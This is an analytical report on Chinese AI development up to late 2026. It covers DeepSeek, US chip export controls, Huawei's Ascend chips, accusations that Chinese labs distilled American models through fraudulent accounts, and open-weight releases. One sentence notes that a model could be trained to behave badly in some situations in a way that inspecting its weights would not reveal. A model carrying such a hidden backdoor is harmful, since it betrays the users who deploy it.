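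Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be difficult to smuggle. The cases The Information reported fit this argument well, but Huawei's orders do not, because nobody needs to hide a shipment when the manufacturer believes the customer is legitimate. The US government issued a stricter rule for chip manufacturers in January 2025, after the dies had reached Huawei.

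### What Liang Wenfeng has said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has complained about chips more consistently than about anything else. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Defenders of the controls often quote this, and it is good evidence because he said it before R1 made the subject politically sensitive.

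Allen, Heim and Huang also misinterpret another of Liang's remarks. Allen reports that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same result, and attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. Heim and Huang also cite the fourfold figure as a compute disadvantage. But in the interview, Liang was comparing China's best methods with the best abroad. He estimated a twofold gap in model design and training and another twofold gap in how well developers used data. Both gaps came from a lack of knowledge, which DeepSeek could reduce through research.

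Two years later, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked online. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the posts, but DeepSeek suspended a new funding round partly because they frustrated Liang. The Chinese business news service Yicai said it had seen minutes of the meeting. In its report, Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang says the biggest gap with the United States is in resources, not in talent or technology. The consultancy Momentum Works published excerpts from a transcript on the same subject.

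The leaked figures deserve caution. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months. Training a model as large as the biggest existing ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. The 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s in the 2025 estimate would alone have had about the processing power of 20,000 H100s. Either that estimate was too high, High-Flyer was using much of the stock, or Liang was understating what he had.

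ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had ways around the controls and was still short of compute. Critics of the controls can cite the workarounds, and defenders can cite the shortage.

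### Huawei and the chips behind V4

If Huawei can replace Nvidia in China, the controls will have made Nvidia lose its Chinese market without denying China much. DeepSeek has become the main test of whether Huawei can do this. In early 2025, industry sources told Allen that DeepSeek thought Huawei's chips and software were years away from being a viable alternative to Nvidia's. Google had needed two to three years to get significant results from a similar move off Nvidia's chips.

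DeepSeek adapted V4, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei said that its chips had done some of the training. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* attributed a delay of months to rewriting the model for Chinese chips, but the article also gives the wrong size for V4, so it is not a strong source. In June, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported a claim by the Shenzhen government and a team led by Huawei that about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had handled the later stages of training V4's larger version. For V3 and R1, those stages took a small fraction of the compute. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers had done well at running finished models but were struggling with training.

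Pre-training a large model from scratch is the harder task. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do this for its next model, V5, on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and that Huawei needed a leading laboratory to prove its chips. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature, a big change from DeepSeek's own assessment in early 2025.

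Estimates of the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 conflict. Epoch AI rates it at about half an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, while Tom's Hardware places a version called the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200. Part of the difference is probably that the 950PR reaches its highest speed with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support directly, so a comparison at that setting favors Huawei's chip. The 950PR is mainly for running models, and Huawei planned to release a version for training them, the 950DT, at the end of 2026.

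Huawei's chips are limited more by quantity than by quality. The company aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, equivalent to perhaps 375,000 H100s by Epoch AI's rating. That is less computing power than Allen's figures imply for the stockpile of TSMC dies. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Washington restricted it in December 2024, but the plan had leaked four months earlier, and Huawei stockpiled memory in the meantime.

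Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a newer design can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, China has plenty of electricity, so high power use is less of a drawback there than in the United States.

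### Washington and Beijing reverse themselves

American policy has changed too often to test either side's theory. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20 chips to China in 2024. The Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. In December it decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and it approved the sales in January 2026.

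Most of the H200s did not arrive. By April, disagreements in both countries over the terms of sale had held up shipments, and Beijing had reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from buying. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* mentions reports of quotas for Chinese chips and requirements to pair foreign hardware with domestic alternatives. In May, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue that year, at least 60% more than in 2025. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* misreports this growth in its headline as a 60% market share.

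When Beijing discourages companies from buying a chip that Washington would sell, export controls are not the only cause of the resulting shortage. Chinese officials may be accepting less compute now to build up Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned on a podcast that DeepSeek launching on Huawei's chips first would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but DeepSeek's V4 came out shortly afterwards, adapted for Huawei's chips.

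Critics who say the controls backfired also need to consider what China would have done without them. In 2014, eight years before the 2022 rules, China began a semiconductor programme that runs to 2030 and has received well over $150 billion. Before Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, the Communist Party had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. Beijing wanted its own chips with or without the controls. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but the restrictions on chipmaking equipment made those chips harder to produce.

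### What the evidence shows by late 2026

China has much less compute than the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, with the American chips more powerful on average. By that count, China did get the "millions of chips" that Amodei feared, though no single laboratory had that many and they were not the best hardware. Graylin and colleagues reported that compute scarcity was a theme of Shanghai's main AI conference in 2026 and that the scarcity affected safety testing as well as training. Z.ai and Moonshot may have to delay their next major models partly because of American limits on renting chips abroad.

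There is much less evidence that the controls lengthened China's capability lag. Asia Society argues that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening the rules. The government tests support a longer current gap than that, but most data series show the gap narrowing since 2022. This counts against the strong claim that denying compute guarantees a growing lead. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them the gap might have closed faster, or China might have moved ahead.

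The two sides do disagree about what should happen next:

| What to watch | If the controls work | If they failed or backfired |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V5, reported for 2027 | DeepSeek returns to Nvidia chips or falls further behind | DeepSeek pre-trains it on Ascend 950s and keeps its distance to the frontier |
| Lag on private tests | Grows as American companies train on much larger clusters | Stays at several months or shrinks |
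| Chinese developers near the frontier | Fewer, as chips go to a handful of companies | As many as now, releasing as often |
| Huawei's output | Remains a few percent of Nvidia's because of memory | Rises quickly, with exports to other countries |

Allen expected the controls to have their most severe effects over the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in compute. Heim calculated that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, with higher energy use and much harder engineering. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that China would be more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the claim was not credible for the most advanced chips.

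V5 will be the best single test, but a delay would be ambiguous. DeepSeek could be late because Huawei's chips are too slow, because it can't get enough of them, or because moving to any new type of chip takes years. The first two reasons would support the defenders of the controls. The third would be a one-time delay, and a Chinese company that had already made the switch would have less reason to buy from Nvidia again.

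## How much was original, copied or stolen

A company that is short of chips can still catch up if it gets good methods and training data from someone else. Several scenarios expected Chinese companies to do so by stealing secrets and model weights from American laboratories. Theft is one of four routes by which a laboratory can acquire a capability that another already has:

- Independent invention: its own researchers work out how to do it.
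- Published research: it uses papers, code or weights that others have chosen to release.
- Distillation through a public service: it puts questions to a competitor's model, as a customer would, and trains its own model on the answers.
- Theft: it takes weights, code or internal documents that the owner kept secret.

American officials often call distillation theft, although it gives a company only the text a model produces. Stealing the weights would give the company the whole model, which it could then run without the owner's knowledge.

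### DeepSeek's own methods

DeepSeek's strongest claim to originality is that it published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in February 2024. OpenAI previewed o1 seven months later, so DeepSeek can't have learned the method by questioning o1. DeepSeek also introduced latent attention in 2024.

DeepSeek also used a lot of published American research. GRPO modifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and latent attention refines a mechanism that Google researchers made central to language models the same year. When OpenAI announced o1, its competitors also learned that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems worked.

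The House China committee obtained records of Nvidia giving DeepSeek technical support to improve and co-design R1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Chip companies often provide such support to large customers.

Western developers have borrowed from DeepSeek in turn. Mistral, a French company, trained its first reasoning model in 2025 with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO method, and Hugging Face added GRPO to its free training software soon after R1 came out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know what they have taken. Some American companies build directly on the weights of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

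### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated, but neither published any findings. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, repeated the accusation. EPIC, an American privacy group, replied that Sacks might be right, but that everyone involved had reasons to portray DeepSeek's progress as a violation of norms whether or not it was one.

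Users had already noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Distillation could have caused this, but so could ordinary pre-training, because by 2024 people had posted many ChatGPT answers on the web.

In the version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in V3's pre-training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such answers on purpose. They also told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's examples.

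R1-Zero supports DeepSeek's account, because it was trained without worked solutions to imitate and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. Distillation is harder to rule out in the rest of the work, because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

Mahmood, a researcher at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, was much more certain. He told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", and noted that the company's paper described using external data. But nearly every developer uses external data, including exam questions and web pages, so this is poor evidence of distillation.

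### Anthropic's count

The most detailed accusation from a company concerns later models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies would have been breaking both its regional restrictions and its terms of service.

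Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, analysed these numbers in his newsletter, Interconnects. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Implied tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
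| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic explained in general terms how it had identified the companies. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It said it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic would be embarrassed if such specific claims were wrong, but it published no logs, so outsiders cannot verify them.

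Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for its next model. They amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek produced with its own models for R1. A modest set of good examples can teach a particular skill, but this many could hardly account for a model's overall ability. Moonshot and MiniMax had larger totals. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of examples at the comparable stage of training. Lambert thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but he still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' abilities.

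Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but told Fox News that the company could not quantify them precisely either.

The companies had good reasons to distil. A laboratory that can't buy enough chips can use an American model to generate training data, in effect using its competitor's compute. Good data is also hard to find in China. Interconnected, a technology blog, described a Chinese team that had tried domestic data vendors and found the quality poor.

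Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret this because it supports export controls. It argued that distilling on such a scale requires advanced chips, so the controls would limit distillation too. But it conceded that distillation lets Chinese companies recover some of the advantage the controls are meant to protect.

### OpenAI and the American government

OpenAI had sent its own complaint to the House China committee on 12 February. In the memo, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI claims China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling U.S. models* (2026), OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Press accounts of the memo give no count of exchanges or estimate of what DeepSeek gained. OpenAI sells subscriptions and DeepSeek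 gives its chatbot away, so OpenAI would benefit if Congress acted against its competitor.

The White House followed on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, wrote in a memo that the government had information about "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by foreign groups, mainly in China. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios did not publish the information. Trump was about to visit Beijing to press for economic concessions, which gave the administration a reason to collect grievances. The State Department then sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar reported.

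On 8 September, NSA (2026) announced a far more detailed joint advisory with the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai along with the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They also listed the models each company had targeted, alleging, for example, that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

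The agencies' list of targeted models is least convincing as evidence about R1. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 12 models that DeepSeek targeted, but at most four of them, all variants of GPT-4, existed when DeepSeek released R1. The rest, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later in 2025 and could only have contributed to updated versions of DeepSeek's models.

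Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies also called V3's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. DeepSeek had presented the sum only as the price of the chip-hours, and buying the data would not have added much. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost about $225,000 at Lambert's upper estimate of their length and o1's price of $60 per million tokens. The much larger saving would be on the research behind the American models, but none of the accusers has estimated it.

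Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". This may be true of the 2026 models, but it is a weak explanation for V3's low compute, which Epoch AI could explain by engineering alone.

The accusations also overlap. The agencies' account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's February account, so it is probably not independent evidence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee reported that much of China's apparent progress relied on extracted capabilities. But they had mainly investigated American companies that use Chinese models, and cited federal investigations for the claim about extraction.

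American officials were open about their interest in the outcome. CISA's acting director warned that distillation threatened to "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The chairmen of the two House committees used their findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and none of the three companies Anthropic accused had replied to Fox News when it published. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander" and said that Beijing took the protection of intellectual property seriously, PC Gamer reported. Neither Kratsios nor the embassy offered evidence.

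Chinese companies probably do distil American models on a large scale. Four competing American companies, now including Google and xAI, have reported it, and distillation is cheap compared with buying chips. It is far less certain how much distillation has helped, and the agencies have published no evidence strong enough to justify the word "core".

### Whether distillation is theft

Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who both worked on China at the National Security Council, think mass distillation is theft. In *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), they compare it with Beijing's past appropriation of foreign technology. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that American trade-secret law covers mass distillation, because the copier receives the kind of output that a legitimate user could get. It thought the case would be different if distillers had obtained the model's hidden reasoning, but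 it saw no evidence that they had. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. That reconstruction may differ from how the model reached the answer.

American developers are in an awkward position to complain, because writers, artists and publishers are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Lambert also pointed out that the companies took no action against academics and American open-model builders who once worried about breaking the same terms of service. But using thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban goes well beyond what those researchers did.

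### Can a follower pass the model it copies?

Many people infer that a company that distils other companies' models can approach the frontier but never pass it. This is true of pure imitation, because a company can't copy a model before it can use it, and a student model that only reproduces its teacher's answers will also reproduce its mistakes.

Developers can filter out many of those mistakes. Suppose a teacher model solves a type of problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and the distiller asks $n$ times. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is

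$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a teacher model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is about 99%. A company that can check the answers will keep only the correct ones, and a student model trained on them may succeed more often than the teacher does in one attempt. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and where Chinese models are closest to the frontier. A company can also combine several teachers. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot used 18.

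Distilled models have outperformed their teacher models before. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time the company's best model despite being smaller than Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to distillation from Opus. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will pass American ones in this way.

Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of training the best models, because a model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, so a follower with few chips remains at a disadvantage however much it copies. A follower with enough chips, however, could do its own reinforcement learning after distilling and could surpass the model it copied.

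Recent releases fit this mixed picture. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. V3's pre-training took nearly two months, so if K3's took about as long, Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training. K3 was still well behind the best American models in the government's hacking tests. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Mythos Preview had no general release, so Z.ai could not have queried it as an ordinary customer. Z.ai may have copied other American models, done its own training, or both.

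### Stolen weights and secrets

OpenAI, Anthropic, the White House and the three agencies have publicly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but not of stealing the weights of an American model. If DeepSeek had released a lightly altered copy of an American model, the owner could have compared the published weights with its own, and no company has reported a match. A laboratory could still privately distill a model from stolen weights, without the risk of having its account blocked, and this would be much harder to detect.

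The evidence of people stealing secrets is stronger. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he pursued a startup in China. The conviction confirms that American laboratories are vulnerable to insiders, but Ding was not working for DeepSeek or any of the other companies named in the advisory.

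The record therefore supports one part of the theft assumption, that Chinese companies would take capabilities from American ones without permission. There is no public evidence for the other part, that China keeps up by stealing model weights, though victims may not know of a theft or may not want to disclose it, and the House committees' report has a classified annex. Stolen algorithms would be the hardest to detect, since a stolen idea leaves no trace in the finished model.

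## Whether Chinese AI is secretive

R1 clearly contradicted the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their best models secret, and other releases followed. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than a billion times. But a developer can publish its weights and still hide its training data, chips and safety tests, and Chinese companies are much more open about some of these than others.

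### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

People call an AI developer open for at least four reasons:

- Open weights: the developer publishes the trained parameters.
- Open methods: the developer explains how it trained the model, in enough detail for other experts to follow.
- Open data and code: outsiders get the training text and the programs used in training, so in principle they could repeat the work.
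- Open organisation: the developer discloses its safety tests, its staff and its compute.

R1 does well on the first two and badly on the third, with a mixed result on the last.

| Kind of openness | What DeepSeek released with R1 | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, under the MIT License | Nothing important |
| Methods | A paper with the reward scheme, the training steps and some failed attempts | Many details of data selection |
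| Data and code | Instructions for running the model | The training data and R1's training code |
| Organisation | The names of the contributors, including some who had left | Safety tests, and how many chips it had |

The missing training data and code limit R1's openness. Within days of the release, engineers at Hugging Face started the Open R1 project to rebuild them. USCC wrote in March 2026 that most Chinese laboratories publish "source code and weights", but the code is usually for running a model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the training data, the training code and the software that prepares the data stay private.

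DeepSeek became more open after the release. In late February 2025 it published several of its engineering tools, including DualPipe, the scheduling method it used for V3. It also reported using an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day to serve V3 and R1 to users, but did not disclose how many chips it had in total. The January paper on R1 had no safety tests, whereas the leading American companies usually publish some when they release a model. DeepSeek added tests to the version published in Nature that September, and rated R1's own safety as moderate.

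Open weights partly make up for missing safety reports because outsiders can run their own tests, as the British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

### How widely people use Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count of downloads, tracking about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. In March 2025, users had downloaded American models 177 million times and Chinese models 97 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one that summer, and by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

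Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from automated scripts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download. But their other measures show the same pattern. Chinese models' share of the text that open models produced on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% over the 14 months ending in January 2026.

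R1 deserves less credit for the popularity of Chinese models than its fame suggests. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of their 1.15 billion downloads. The other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives (models that others make by adapting an existing one) were based on Qwen. Alibaba publishes many models small enough for ordinary hardware, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. DeepSeek's main models are too large for most people to run themselves, so it does better on OpenRouter, where it had the largest share.

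According to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Alibaba was developing Qwen long before DeepSeek became famous. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's rise began in September 2024, four months before R1's release.

Other counts differ mostly in what they include. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* (2025) reported a study in which China's share among popular new models was 44.2% and the United States' was 27.9%.

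Chinese sources give much higher figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted that August. Hugging Face's count for Qwen is still 2.6 times the figure for Meta, according to Constellation Research (2026). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, nearly nine times Lambert and Brand's total from four months earlier. That figure probably includes downloads from other websites and of other kinds of model.

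Foreign scientists and companies rely on these models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers that used only one family of models, and an open one, 60.5% used a Chinese family. According to Taipei Times (2026), a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that about 80% of the companies pitching to it that used open-source AI were using Chinese models. This is one investor's impression of startups seeking funding, so it is weak evidence about large companies.

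These numbers are hard to reconcile with an effort to hide what Chinese models can do, since thousands of foreign researchers are free to examine them in detail and publish what they find.

### Why Chinese companies publish

Liang Wenfeng explained his reasons for publishing DeepSeek's research in a July 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk, six months before R1. He thought that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's value lay in its team and their accumulated know-how. He also said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that publishing earns a company respect, which helps it attract talent. These reasons apply to leading companies as well as those trying to catch up.

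Most of the other motives depend on a company being behind its competitors. A company with the best model can charge for access, while one with the third-best has trouble getting anyone to try it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

In 2024, Robin Li of Baidu, which was selling a closed model, argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. He changed his mind after DeepSeek's free model took the attention, and told investors in February 2025 that its success had shown how much open release helps people adopt a model. Baidu published the weights of several of its ERNIE models that summer.

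Open weights also ease foreign customers' distrust. Many companies and governments will not send confidential documents to a server in China. With open weights, a bank in Frankfurt can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending its documents elsewhere. The bank still has to trust that nobody trained the model to behave badly in some situations, because this is hard to rule out by examining the weights.

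The shortage of compute is another reason to publish weights. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. It published the weights the following week, so other companies could serve the model on their own chips. Moonshot earns less from those companies' users than from its own subscribers, but it could not have served those users itself.

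In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, Cheung and Wang (2026) also see the compute shortage as the main reason for official support. They add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their chips for.

Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial motive. It sells cloud computing, and a developer who builds on Qwen is a likely customer. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as a family of models in many sizes that developers reuse as a general foundation. If enough developers build on it, toolmakers and chipmakers will support Qwen first, and it will become a standard without a formal agreement.

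### Official support, and the American response

The Chinese government has encouraged open release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and sharing, which some newspapers took as an endorsement of open-weight models. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in an Australian think tank's outlet, The Strategist, argued that he had not specifically endorsed them and had left room for closed models. An article in The Wire China (2026) said that openness had so far suited both the industry and Beijing, but that limits might now be necessary.

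Washington and OpenAI responded to the Chinese releases by moving toward open models. Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American open models and argued that they could become global standards in business and research. Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

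Developers took up OpenAI's larger model quickly. By Lambert and Brand's measure, its adoption was at least 17 times what they would expect for a model of its size, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell short of expectations. Scientists have been slower to adopt OpenAI's open models, which appear in only 0.7% of papers in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, though the models had been out for just a year when the study appeared.

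The American government worried about losing the market for open models to China. It would have had little reason to if Western analysts had been right that Chinese AI was secretive.

### What Chinese companies keep to themselves

Chinese companies are most secretive about chips. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that training the best Chinese models still relies largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which Chinese companies use through partners abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls such rentals in Asia an "open secret". The companies have reason not to name their suppliers, because Washington could then cut off the supply. This secrecy is largely a result of the export controls and would probably shrink without them.

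Some companies also keep their best models closed. ByteDance, whose Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots, has mostly kept its flagship models private. Alibaba long did the same with Max, the top tier of Qwen, selling access to it while giving away the smaller models. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of a Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time.

Three months later Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, size, test scores or any plan to open it. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reported that customers could use it only through a monthly subscription costing 39 to 312 yuan. Alibaba was probably protecting its revenue, since it had gone back to the way it sold earlier Max models. Caution about regulation may also have played a part, because Beijing had proposed new limits on AI exports a few weeks before the launch.

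A company can also publish less than it has built. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is sensible, because the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But outsiders can no longer assume that a company's published weights show everything its models can do. Tests of the public version will understate what the company has, as they already do for American companies.

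In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information or that the American government would detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff.

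Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the travel instruction was advice, not a formal ban. Still, the reports suggest that officials thought DeepSeek's researchers knew valuable things that were not in its papers. Aschenbrenner had argued that a person could explain a laboratory's secret recipe in an hour-long phone call. If he was right, limits on researchers' travel protect more than one might expect given how much DeepSeek publishes.

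### Beijing's draft export rules

The strongest evidence of a move towards secrecy is Beijing's proposals. In July 2026 Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). American models such as Mythos had added to the officials' concern. Yet the lab leaders whom Graylin and colleagues met that month reported no government pressure to close their models. Either the pressure had not reached them, or they preferred not to mention it to foreign visitors.

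In August, Cheung and Wang described the emerging policy as "tiered governance", in which companies would release basic models freely, officials would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. A company would need a licence to export the weights or core technical secrets of a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk:

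- It took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

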